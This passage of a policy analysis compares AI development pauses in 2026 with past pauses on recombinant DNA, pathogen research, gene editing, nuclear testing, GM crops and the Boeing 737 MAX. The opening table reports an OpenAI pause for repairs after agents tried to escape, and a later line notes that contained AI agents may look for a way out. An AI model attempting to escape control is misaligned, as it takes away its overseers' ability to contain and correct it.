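| OpenAI, summer | Training, after an incident | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, with the largest run on hold until 28 August | Tighter isolation and wider monitoring |
| Anthropic, summer | Training and testing, after an incident | Some cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks | Anthropic's own decision |
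| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use, after an incident | Training, testing and tool use for the most capable models | 11 days | Repairs after agents tried to escape |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Release, after poor test results | The October launch | No end date announced in September | Better behaviour in OpenAI's tests |
| Anthropic, November | Training, planned | Pre-training of the next model | At least six weeks | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress |
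| Anthropic, November | Release, planned | General release of new frontier models | No set end | Better misuse classifiers |

The two completed pauses on release lasted months, while the pauses after incidents mostly lasted days or weeks. One reason is that a company can still use a model it hasn't released, but pausing training delays every later model too. An incident also gives engineers specific faults to fix, so they can tell fairly quickly when they are done. It is harder to decide when a misuse classifier is good enough, and a company without a fixed standard can either wait a long time or declare success whenever it likes.

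### Do companies pause when it costs them?

AI companies do slow down voluntarily when the sacrifice is moderate. Anthropic gave up an early lead in chatbots in 2022 and part of its lead with Mythos in 2026. OpenAI lost 11 days of work on its best models in September, and said this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. These examples refute the claim that no company will slow down unless a law forces it to.

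The costs are hard to check, however, because the companies supplied most of the estimates. None of the 2026 pauses required a company to take its main product off the market. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay calling for slower progress.

Planned share offerings made delays more awkward. Anthropic filed confidentially for an offering on 1 June, and Fortune (2026) described a race with OpenAI to reach the stock market. In a draft prospectus, Anthropic told investors that new models drive its revenue and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). It also acknowledged that it must divide limited funds between computing, staff and safety. In one sample week in July, safety work took about 6% of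 the computing power it used for AI research. David Hsu of the Wharton School said Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while admitting that the technology's abilities could outpace safety (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

Anthropic's computing contracts add to the pressure not to pause. It has agreed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over seven to ten years, mostly under agreements it can't cancel, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If the payments were spread evenly, six weeks of them would come to roughly $5 billion to $7 billion. Anthropic would still have to pay if it delayed training, but it could use the chips to serve customers or do safety research, so not all of the money would be wasted.

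Anthropic could afford to delay training its latest AI model. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and raised another $81 billion when it listed on 19 November. Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced it, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise is poor evidence that markets reward caution, though, because index funds had to buy the shares that day.

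Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators on its own but won't slow down much unless the whole industry does. The six-week delay is a partial exception, though it is shorter than the gap between the leading American developers, which Amodei says is usually a few months.

### An accord without penalties

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, but it does not require the companies to pause. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

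The accord may still help outsiders find out what companies are doing. Amodei writes that it encourages companies across the industry to take steps like Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators. An auditor who saw the training schedule could confirm that a delay was real, which nobody could do for the pauses of 2026. But a company that stopped cooperating would face only embarrassment. That did not stop Anthropic, which removed its pledge in February, from completing the largest share offering on record nine months later.

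Securities law may now do more than the accord to deter companies from lying about their pauses. A listed company that misleads its investors about a delay can face lawsuits and penalties. But securities law doesn't require a company to delay anything, and the company's shareholders may prefer that it doesn't.

### Do rivals use the time to overtake?

ChatGPT's launch is the best evidence that companies lose ground when they pause alone. OpenAI released it while Anthropic was holding Claude back, and it reshaped the industry. The damage to Anthropic was not permanent, since Claude 3, released in March 2024, was by some measures the most capable AI system available to the public at the time.

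The 2026 record is less clear. Rivals released strong models during several of the pauses, but had usually started work on them long before. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI's September pause began, so it can't have developed the model in response. A month later Mowshowitz judged Opus 5.5 clearly the best model available. Anthropic would probably have taken the lead anyway, although the pause and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra may have helped it stay ahead. OpenAI did not give exact dates for its two-week pause in the summer, so it is hard to match to rivals' releases.

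Mythos is a stronger example, because the hold lasted long enough for OpenAI to catch up. Anthropic also struggled against OpenAI that summer, and its revenue growth slowed to 45% over the third quarter. Mowshowitz blames several unpopular models, problems with Fable's data-retention rules, the strength of OpenAI's Astra and perhaps the season. The four-month hold may have contributed, but its effect is impossible to separate from these.

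Google continued to release models in the autumn, launching four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The same piece reports that Google claimed first place for the last of them on an index of coding ability. A Google manager had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. If Google uses Anthropic's delay to pull ahead, the effect won't be visible until well into 2027, when the postponed model would otherwise have been ready.

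## What pauses on biological research achieved

Biologists have paused risky experiments several times since the 1970s. In 1974, they stopped some work on recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms so that it can multiply inside a living cell. That pause ended partly because they developed bacteria so weak that almost none would survive outside the laboratory, a built-in safeguard that they could test. Many experiments had to use these bacteria when the work resumed. Later pauses on dangerous viruses and human gene editing had no comparable test for deciding when to resume.

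### The 1974 letter

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was working with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours. The biologist Robert Pollack warned him that tumour genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium common in laboratories and human intestines. Berg couldn't be certain his staff were safe, so he postponed further experiments. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, and the bacteria copied it and became resistant. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the US National Academy of Sciences to investigate the dangers, and the academy asked Berg for help.

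Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to postpone two kinds of experiment:

- Giving bacteria antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, if those bacteria didn't already have it.
- Joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria.

Berg and his co-signatories asked only that researchers think carefully before using other animal DNA. The halt would last until scientists understood the hazards better or had adequate ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. They admitted that they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that worthwhile research would suffer.

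Boyer and Cohen signed the letter, although they had as much to gain from the technique as anyone. Some Europeans were still suspicious. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) quotes the Zurich biologist Charles Weissmann, who recalled a colleague saying that the Americans had obtained some interesting first results and would probably keep exploring them while discouraging everyone else. Beijing reacted similarly to American calls for an AI slowdown in 2026.

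Many scientists protested the moratorium, but everyone observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. There were no inspectors to confirm this, but few laboratories could do the work, the halt covered only some experiments, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded most of the field and could withdraw its money. AI developers have many more competitors and mostly don't depend on government grants.

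### What Asilomar decided

The halt lasted about seven months. In February 1975, 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end it. They included 52 foreign scientists from 15 countries, 16 journalists and four lawyers, according to the National Institutes of Health's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976). James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the 1974 letter, but at the meeting he and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg opposed both the pause and any joint declaration (*The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*).

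Most participants agreed that the work should go ahead with containment to match the estimated risk. The organisers set out four levels in the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975):

- **Minimal risk:** the ordinary precautions of a clinical laboratory, such as wearing coats and not eating at the bench.
- **Low risk:** access for laboratory staff only, and safety cabinets for work that could release droplets into the air.
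- **Moderate risk:** gloves, air pressure kept low so that air flows inwards, and host bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory.
- **High risk:** air locks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste, and host bacteria rigorously tested to show that they can't spread.

The scientists at the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA wanted strict standards at first, which could change as they learned more. Some experiments had to wait because no available containment was good enough. These included copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes, copying toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

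The statement was advice, so individual scientists had to apply it until governments wrote rules. NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976, almost two years after the letter. The guidelines renamed the levels of physical containment P1 to P4 and added a separate scale, EK1 to EK3, for how well the bacteria themselves would prevent escape.

### A limit of one in 100 million

Time's *Making a Safer Microbe* reported that at Asilomar the geneticist Roy Curtiss proposed weakening *E. coli* so that it would die if it escaped, and volunteered to make the strain. The standard laboratory strain, K-12, already survived poorly in the human bowel and qualified for the containment level EK1. A strain could qualify for EK2 only if laboratory tests showed that it was much safer.

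EK2 allowed no more than one bacterial cell in 100 million to preserve the added DNA, either by surviving or by passing it to another microbe. *Appendix I. Biological Containment*, part of a later edition of the guidelines, defines this limit for bacteria kept in conditions designed to resemble the natural environment. EK3 required the same performance plus confirmation in animals.

The number of bacteria expected to preserve the DNA after an escape is:

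expected survivors = N ÷ 10⁸

Here N is the number of bacteria that escape. If a laboratory worker swallowed 1,000 bacteria, the expected number of survivors would be 0.00001, or about a one in 100,000 chance that any survived. But a litre of dense culture can hold around 10¹² bacteria, and if all of it went down a drain, about 10,000 might preserve the DNA. The guidelines therefore always combined weakened bacteria with physical containment, and restricted large volumes when the product was known to be harmful.

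The combinations for putting random fragments of an organism's DNA into *E. coli* show how this worked:

| Source of the DNA | Required containment |
|---|---|
| Primates | P3 with EK3, or P4 with EK2 |
| Other mammals, and birds | P3 with EK2 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 with EK2 |
| Plants | P2 with EK1 |
| Harmless bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* | P1 with EK1 |

Some experiments had lighter rules, such as those on uncontaminated embryonic tissue. For primate DNA, using a better-tested strain (EK3) would let researchers work in a laboratory less secure than P4, which gave them a practical reason to develop one. But according to *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977), nobody had submitted an EK3 system by January 1977, so most primate experiments still needed a P4 laboratory.

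Curtiss's strain, χ1776, was among the first to qualify as EK2. A strain's developer had to submit test data to an advisory committee, and the director of NIH made the final decision. Certification covered a particular combination of bacterium and vector, the piece of DNA that carries the added genes. The later edition of the guidelines requires new data after a substantial change and lets the director withdraw certification. After a withdrawal, researchers would normally have to move their DNA into another strain or work in a more secure laboratory.

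This is the closest precedent for the kind of rule Harris wants. NIH set a numerical standard, required evidence, and allowed the riskier work to proceed only once a strain had passed. The main difference is that EK2 tested whether bacteria would escape by accident, not whether someone could deliberately undo the protection. A competent biologist could have moved the added DNA from χ1776 into a hardier strain. Harris's removal-cost test concerns that kind of attacker, so a safeguard equivalent to EK2 would not be enough for published weights.

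Researchers also did not always comply. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to copy the rat insulin gene, used a vector that NIH had not yet certified. They later destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved vector. The breach caused no known harm, but it happened even though the rules were clear, the researchers depended on federal money, and an approved alternative existed.

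### Why NIH relaxed the rules

Within a few years, most specialists concluded that the original fears were exaggerated. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, experts on infection judged that adding DNA was very unlikely to turn K-12 into a bacterium that could cause an epidemic. NIH scientists then put the DNA of a mouse virus into weakened *E. coli* and exposed mice to the bacteria. The bacteria almost never infected the mice, although the virus itself infected them easily. Curtiss, who had initially supported the moratorium, came to see K-12 experiments as harmless and called for less strict containment rules.

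European biologists wanted rules like the American ones so that neither side would have a competitive advantage. Cassata and de Chadarevian found that the European Molecular Biology Organization, an association of leading scientists, influenced both the creation and later dismantling of the US guidelines. A new European laboratory in Heidelberg had built a high-containment facility for recombinant DNA research, but the relaxed rules soon made it obsolete.

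NIH made its first major reductions to the required containment levels in December 1978 and more over the next few years. It could do this because the guidelines treated the levels as provisional and provided for regular review. Most of the evidence for the reductions came from experiments that scientists carried out under containment after the halt ended. This supports Amodei's argument for letting AI development continue in controlled steps, although a contained test of a bacterium may be safer than one of an AI agent that can look for a way out.

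### Did the recombinant DNA pause reduce risk?

Historians still disagree about the 1975 Asilomar meeting. Luis Campos, who organised a conference there for the meeting's fiftieth anniversary in 2025, describes three competing accounts in Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*. In one, the meeting was a model of responsible self-government; in another, a needless disruption of science; and in the third, an elitist exercise that excluded other people.

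The first account fits what people knew at the time. In 1974 nobody had good evidence that the experiments were safe, and a few months' delay was a small loss compared with a possible epidemic. Berg later suggested that caution at the start had helped the technology succeed. In this view, the scientists were right to stop even though the danger turned out to be small, because they had to decide before anyone knew that.

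The second account depends more on what scientists learned later. If the experiments were almost harmless, the halt prevented almost no harm, while the guidelines delayed medical research for years. Supporters can answer that only careful work revealed how low the risk was, but the public still paid for some containment it didn't need. The same caution would have been worth much more for a dangerous technology. The outcome with recombinant DNA is therefore weak evidence about whether a pause on AI would prevent a disaster.

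Critics have a better case against how scientists made the decision. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) argues that the scientists made a public show of responsibility, announcing limits on their own work before outsiders could impose them. NIH funded the research and also wrote the rules. Curtiss belonged to the committee that reviewed applications to certify weakened strains while he was developing one himself. The government added more members of the public to the committee in 1978, after the main structure was in place.

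The scientists' choice of questions also affected the result. Earlier in the decade, the public had debated whether people should redesign human beings. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* describes how that concern faded after Asilomar as attention moved to accidental leaks and who should regulate research. The meeting paid little attention to deliberate attacks with biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty between governments, took effect a month after the meeting (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*).

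The scientists also shared control with government. The guidelines initially bound only researchers funded by NIH. Other federal agencies soon required them too, but enforced them by threatening to withhold grants (Congressional Research Service, 1982), so private companies that took no federal money could ignore them. Congress never passed a law, but some cities did. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, spoke of "Frankensteins" in the laboratories at Harvard and MIT, and in 1976 the city stopped the riskier experiments while a panel of residents studied them. The panel recommended allowing the experiments with extra precautions, which the city made law in 1977.

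More towns around Boston adopted similar laws even as fear of the technology declined. According to *Asilomar Goes Underground*, biotechnology companies and their investors welcomed the laws because a predictable local rule was better for business than uncertainty. Academics disliked outside regulation much more than the companies did.

### The bird flu pause of 2012

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets. Scientists study flu in ferrets because the animals catch it and pass it on much as people do. H5N1 rarely infected humans, but more than half of those with confirmed infections had died. In December, a US advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details that could help someone repeat the work.

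On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause on experiments that could make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They wanted time to explain the benefits of the research and let governments review the safety rules. The pause ended up lasting a year, but it didn't cover completed research. The journals published both papers by June 2012, after the advisory board changed its mind.

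Researchers appear to have kept to the pause, which was easy to monitor because only a few groups did such work. They ended it themselves in January 2013, when 40 of them wrote that scientists could resume in countries that had decided on safety conditions. The United States had not yet finished its funding rules, so researchers there and those using American money elsewhere had to wait. The decisions on safety conditions relied mainly on secure laboratories and a judgement that the benefits justified the risk. Unlike the guidelines that followed Asilomar, they did not require a safer version of the virus.

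### The US funding pause, 2014 to 2017

Accidents at government laboratories renewed concern about research on dangerous pathogens in 2014. Dozens of workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, the agency accidentally contaminated a milder flu sample with H5N1, and staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. On 17 October the White House stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. Such work is often called gain-of-function research. The government also asked researchers to pause existing projects of this kind, whether federally or privately funded.

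The pause affected 21 projects. NIH later exempted ten, five on flu and five on MERS, under a rule allowing work urgently needed for public health or national security. Scientists trying to develop MERS treatments, for example, needed a strain that could make mice ill. The exemptions made the pause less harmful to medicine, but they show that officials had first made it too broad.

A later dispute suggests that officials had also drawn the pause too narrowly. EcoHealth Alliance, an American nonprofit, had an NIH grant for coronavirus research with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In 2016 NIH decided that the plan to build hybrid bat coronaviruses fell outside the pause, as long as the researchers reported any hybrid that grew much faster than the original. NIH told Congress in 2021 that mice infected with one hybrid had become sicker than those given the original virus, and that EcoHealth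 had not reported this promptly. NIH also said that the viruses in these experiments were too different from the COVID-19 virus to have become it. Because the pause applied only to work that officials expected to make a virus more dangerous, its coverage depended heavily on how well they could predict an experiment's result.

The pause ended on 19 December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services introduced a new review. Before the department funded work that might create an enhanced pandemic virus, a panel had to consider whether the research was scientifically sound, whether a safer method could answer the same question and whether the benefits justified the risks. It approved two flu projects in 2018, but the public learned of this only when *Science* reported it the next year. The department did not name the reviewers. Only a few projects ever reached the panel, and research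 the department did not fund was exempt.

Whether the pause made anyone safer depends on how dangerous the experiments were. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Tom Inglesby estimated that a laboratory working with such a flu virus had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance per year of starting a pandemic. If all 11 projects that were not exempt had carried that risk for three years, the pause would have prevented 33 laboratory-years of work and avoided a pandemic risk of roughly 0.3% to 3%. That would be a large benefit, given how many people a flu pandemic could kill. But some of the projects were probably less dangerous, and Fouchier calculated a risk many orders of magnitude lower for his own laboratory. We can't tell which estimate is right from the lack of a known accident during the pause, because three years would most likely pass without one under either estimate.

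### The 2025 executive order

The US government published a stricter policy in May 2024, covering more pathogens and giving universities more responsibility for identifying dangerous projects. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until his administration had replaced the policy. The order also cut off funding for such work in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight, and asked officials for a plan to deal with research that receives no federal money.

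The order covers more than the 2014 pause, which named only three kinds of virus. NIH reviewed its grants that summer and told researchers on dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis, to suspend work. Several scientists objected that their experiments were routine and could not cause a pandemic. Institutions that break the rules could lose federal funding for up to five years.

The new policy was due within 120 days, but the deadline passed in September 2025 without one. The end of the pause therefore depended on a document that did not exist, whereas scientists in 1976 at least knew which tests a weakened strain had to pass. The AI pause in the Sanders and Casar bill has the same weakness as the research pause.

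### Gene-edited babies

Heritable gene editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so the resulting child can pass the change to later generations. The tool CRISPR made such changes much easier after 2012. In March 2015 a group of scientists and ethicists, including Berg and David Baltimore from the 1974 committee, publicly urged researchers not to try it in patients. That December, the organisers of an international summit called it irresponsible to proceed before scientists had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed. *Trust in Science* compares this sequence of informal discussions, a published appeal and a larger conference to the events before and after the 1974 letter.

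This time one scientist went against his peers. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, China, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable the CCR5 gene to protect them from HIV, although doctors already had safe ways to prevent a father with HIV from infecting his child. The edits did not exactly match the natural mutation that gives some people protection, and he could not show that the girls were resistant. A third edited child was born in 2019.

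Scientists around the world condemned He Jiankui's experiment. In December 2019 a Chinese court found him guilty of practising medicine illegally, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000). It also convicted two of his colleagues. From March 2021, China's criminal law specifically banned implanting edited human embryos, with a maximum sentence of seven years in the most serious cases. In the United States, Congress had been using annual spending laws since late 2015 to stop regulators from considering trials of edited embryos intended for pregnancy.

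Some scientists thought the original appeals were too vague. In 2017, the US National Academies said clinical trials might be acceptable for serious diseases under strict conditions, and He Jiankui cited their report in support of his work. In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries proposed a clearer moratorium, in which governments would allow no clinical use for perhaps five years and then set their own conditions. Others opposed it, arguing that existing laws were enough or that a moratorium would be hard to lift.

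The appeals probably discouraged other researchers, since nobody has confirmed any more births of edited children after the three in China. But one small team ignored them, and any damage to those children's DNA can't be reversed. In 2025 new American companies began raising money to study embryo editing, and three organisations representing cell and gene therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium.

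### Stopping mirror life before it exists

The most recent effort concerns mirror bacteria, which nobody has built yet. Proteins and DNA could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but all known life makes its DNA from one form and its proteins almost entirely from one. Scientists can already make some mirror-image molecules, and with enough progress they might build a whole bacterium from them.

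In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that a bacterium built from mirror-image molecules could be exceptionally dangerous. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might all fail to fight it off. The viruses and other microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not attack it either. The group thought building one would take at least a decade. It recommended that nobody try without compelling evidence of safety, and that funders refuse to pay for the work.

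Several members of the group had hoped to create mirror cells themselves, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who gave up her project. Stopping was easier for them than it would be for an AI company, because no mirror organism was close to completion and nobody was selling one. A built-in safeguard like Curtiss's would be less reassuring for mirror bacteria. The group considered making them depend on a nutrient found only in laboratories, but warned that someone could remove the dependence or that the bacteria might evolve past it.

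Critics replied that the danger was speculative and that a broad ban could stop useful chemistry. Mirror-image proteins might make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Most of the dispute is therefore about where research should stop. One option is to forbid only the last step, the assembly of a living cell, but by then laboratories might have published nearly everything needed to assemble one. Another is to forbid building the mirror ribosome, the machine that would make mirror proteins. That would leave a much larger safety margin but could deprive drug researchers of the cheapest way to produce long mirror proteins.

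## What pauses on weapons tests, crops, aircraft and facial recognition achieved

Governments and companies have also paused nuclear tests, approvals of genetically modified crops, flights of the Boeing 737 MAX and sales of facial recognition to police. The 737 MAX pause had the clearest ending. The plane stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months and returned to service with specific repairs.

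### Nuclear tests

Between 1953 and 1958, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). Radioactive fallout frightened people around the world, and in March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing. That summer, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out whether they could detect cheating on a ban. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (equal to 1,000 tonnes of TNT) and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons.

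The day after the scientists finished, President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. All three countries hurried through more tests before negotiations opened on 31 October. They never signed an agreement to stop. Time reported that autumn that the American and British promise held only as long as Western monitors detected no Soviet explosion. The Soviet Union tested twice more in early November, and the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* dates the halt from that month.

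The year ended without a treaty, and Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though it did not. France, which had not promised to pause, exploded its first nuclear bomb in February 1960. American military leaders were pressing for new tests, and the two sides could not agree on inspections. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it was resuming tests. It had carried out three by 5 September, when President Kennedy ordered the United States to resume underground testing, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

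The Soviet Union carried out 57 tests in the last four months of 1961, including one of 50 megatons, the largest human-made explosion ever. It must have prepared many of them during the testing halt. Critics of a halt in AI development fear a similar rush afterwards, using computing power built up during the halt. Better monitoring would not have saved the nuclear halt, because the Soviet government broke it openly.

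Disagreement over inspections also shaped the treaty that followed. American negotiators wanted about 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory and later suggested eight to ten. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had offered two or three, but he withdrew that offer in July 1963. He later wrote that inspectors would have found "we were in a relatively weak position". The American, British and Soviet governments therefore left out underground tests. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, signed that August, banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which other countries could detect without sending inspectors.

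The treaty ended atmospheric testing by its three original members and greatly reduced fallout, but it did little to slow the arms race. Burr and Montford argue that it helped the superpowers develop weapons by making underground tests routine. France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. Some underground tests leaked radioactive gas across borders. The National Security Archive (2013) published documents showing that Washington and Moscow avoided criticizing each other publicly over these possible breaches, which limited the value of detecting them.

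The present halt has lasted much longer. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, the United States in 1992 and China, officially, in 1996. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, adopted in 1996, prohibits all nuclear explosions but can't take effect until 44 named countries ratify it. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that nine haven't, including the United States and China, and that Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even so, there have been fewer than a dozen tests since 1996, six by North Korea, compared with more than 2,000 before, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). One reason is that the United States can now check its warheads with supercomputer simulations, so it gives up less by not testing than it would have in 1961.

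### How monitors detect a test

An underground explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction and sends out strong compression waves. In an earthquake, two masses of rock slide past each other, which produces stronger sideways (shear) waves. Analysts compare the two kinds of wave to tell a test from an earthquake. The treaty's monitoring network also detects sound in the air and oceans and samples the air for radioactive particles. In February 2026, 307 of its 337 planned facilities were certified.

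The network can identify explosions anywhere in the world down to about 500 tonnes of TNT, a thirtieth the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Its designers had aimed for 1,000 tonnes. Robert Floyd, who runs the treaty organisation, told Chernenko in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* that the network will become more sensitive but will never detect explosions with yields close to zero. The treaty relies on consultations and on-site inspections for those. About 250 experts practised an inspection in Namibia in 2026, but they can't carry out a real one until the treaty takes effect.

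In February 2026 the US government accused China of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded an explosion of magnitude 2.75 from 720 kilometres away, and that China had muffled it by setting it off in a large underground chamber (Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*). China called the accusation "entirely unfounded". CTBTO (2026), the test-ban treaty organisation, confirmed two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart, but said they were far too weak for it to establish the cause from its data alone.

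A formula that seismologists use for explosions in hard rock gives an idea of the difficulty:

magnitude ≈ 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(Y)

Y is the explosion's size in kilotons. A magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to about 0.005 kilotons, or 5 tonnes, which could easily be an ordinary chemical explosion. But a big enough chamber can in theory weaken the signal by a factor of about 70, so the same reading could come from a nuclear explosion of nearly 400 tonnes. On 30 September the United States set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve its detection of muffled tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026).

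President Trump has threatened to resume American nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with Russia and China. Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech by the head of a group that campaigns for the test-ban treaty, says that no country was openly violating the treaty in October and that nobody had independently confirmed the American accusations. In November a Russian envoy warned that Moscow would respond to any other country's test with "appropriate and proportionate" measures (Comănescu, 2026, *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global. Rusia amenință cu un răspuns proporțional*). Four days later Trump, Xi and Putin agreed in Shenzhen to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks. European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*, an account of their declaration, mentions no promise about testing.

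### Genetically modified crops

In the European Union, a company needs approval before it can sell or grow a genetically modified (GM) crop. Approvals stopped in October 1998, though the EU never formally adopted a halt. In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM products.

The United States, Canada and Argentina, which all export GM crops, complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003 that Europe had stopped approving them. European officials "categorically denied" that a moratorium existed, according to *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, from the Office of the US Trade Representative. In September 2006 the WTO panel found that a moratorium had been in place from at least June 1999 to August 2003, when the case began, and had applied to every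 pending application. According to InforMEA's summary, the panel found that five governments, the European Commission or both had prevented approvals.

The panel ruled that the EU's halt had caused "undue delay", which trade rules forbid, because the EU had neither approved nor rejected the crops. It found such delay in 24 of 27 product applications, according to an account posted by Our World Is Not for Sale. Reuters' *Biotech industry hails WTO ruling, greens annoyed* (2006) reported from the interim ruling that six countries had also broken the rules by banning products the EU had already approved. But the panel did not decide whether GM crops were safe, and CORDIS notes that the EU kept its right to assess their risks before approval.

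By then the general halt had ended. The labelling and tracing rules took effect in April 2004, and the Commission approved imports of a GM sweetcorn the next month. The EU has since approved dozens of GM crops for import, and European farmers feed their animals large amounts of imported GM soya.

Cultivation of GM crops in the EU hardly recovered. The only one that farmers there grow commercially is MON 810, an insect-resistant maize approved before the halt and grown mostly in Spain. The EU approved a GM potato for industrial starch in 2010, but its maker, BASF, stopped selling it in Europe two years later. In 2015 the EU let national governments ban cultivation without showing that a crop was dangerous, and within months seventeen countries and parts of two others had imposed bans.

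Another maize, known as 1507, shows the obstacles companies faced. Its developer applied for permission to grow it in 2001, and the EU's food safety authority found it safe. In 2013 an EU court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully delayed the decision. The next year 19 of the 28 governments opposed approval, too few to reject it under the voting rules, but the Commission still did not approve the maize.

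The five governments' condition covered only labelling and tracing, but many Europeans objected to GM crops for other reasons, such as the effect on neighbouring farms or the power of seed companies. Nobody had said what evidence would answer those objections, so meeting the condition reopened the market for imports but barely changed cultivation. A pause on AI releases could have a similar result if its formal condition was a set of tests but many of its supporters wanted to stop the technology altogether.

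### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty reading from one sensor caused software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. Many pilots had never heard of MCAS before the first crash.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had the power to ground the aircraft after the first crash, but it only told pilots how to respond. In December 2018 it estimated that without a repair, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the repair. After the second crash, China grounded its fleet within a day and Europe followed. The FAA, which had certified the aircraft, grounded it on 13 March, three days after the crash.

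Nearly 400 aircraft stopped flying, and dozens of airlines had to comply. Before the FAA let the aircraft fly again in November 2020, it required several changes:

- MCAS had to compare two sensors and stay off if they disagreed.
- The software could push the nose down only once for each event, and never so hard that pilots couldn't pull it back up.
- Boeing had to separate some wiring and update the flight computers.
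- Pilots had to train in a simulator, which Boeing had tried to avoid when it sold the aircraft.

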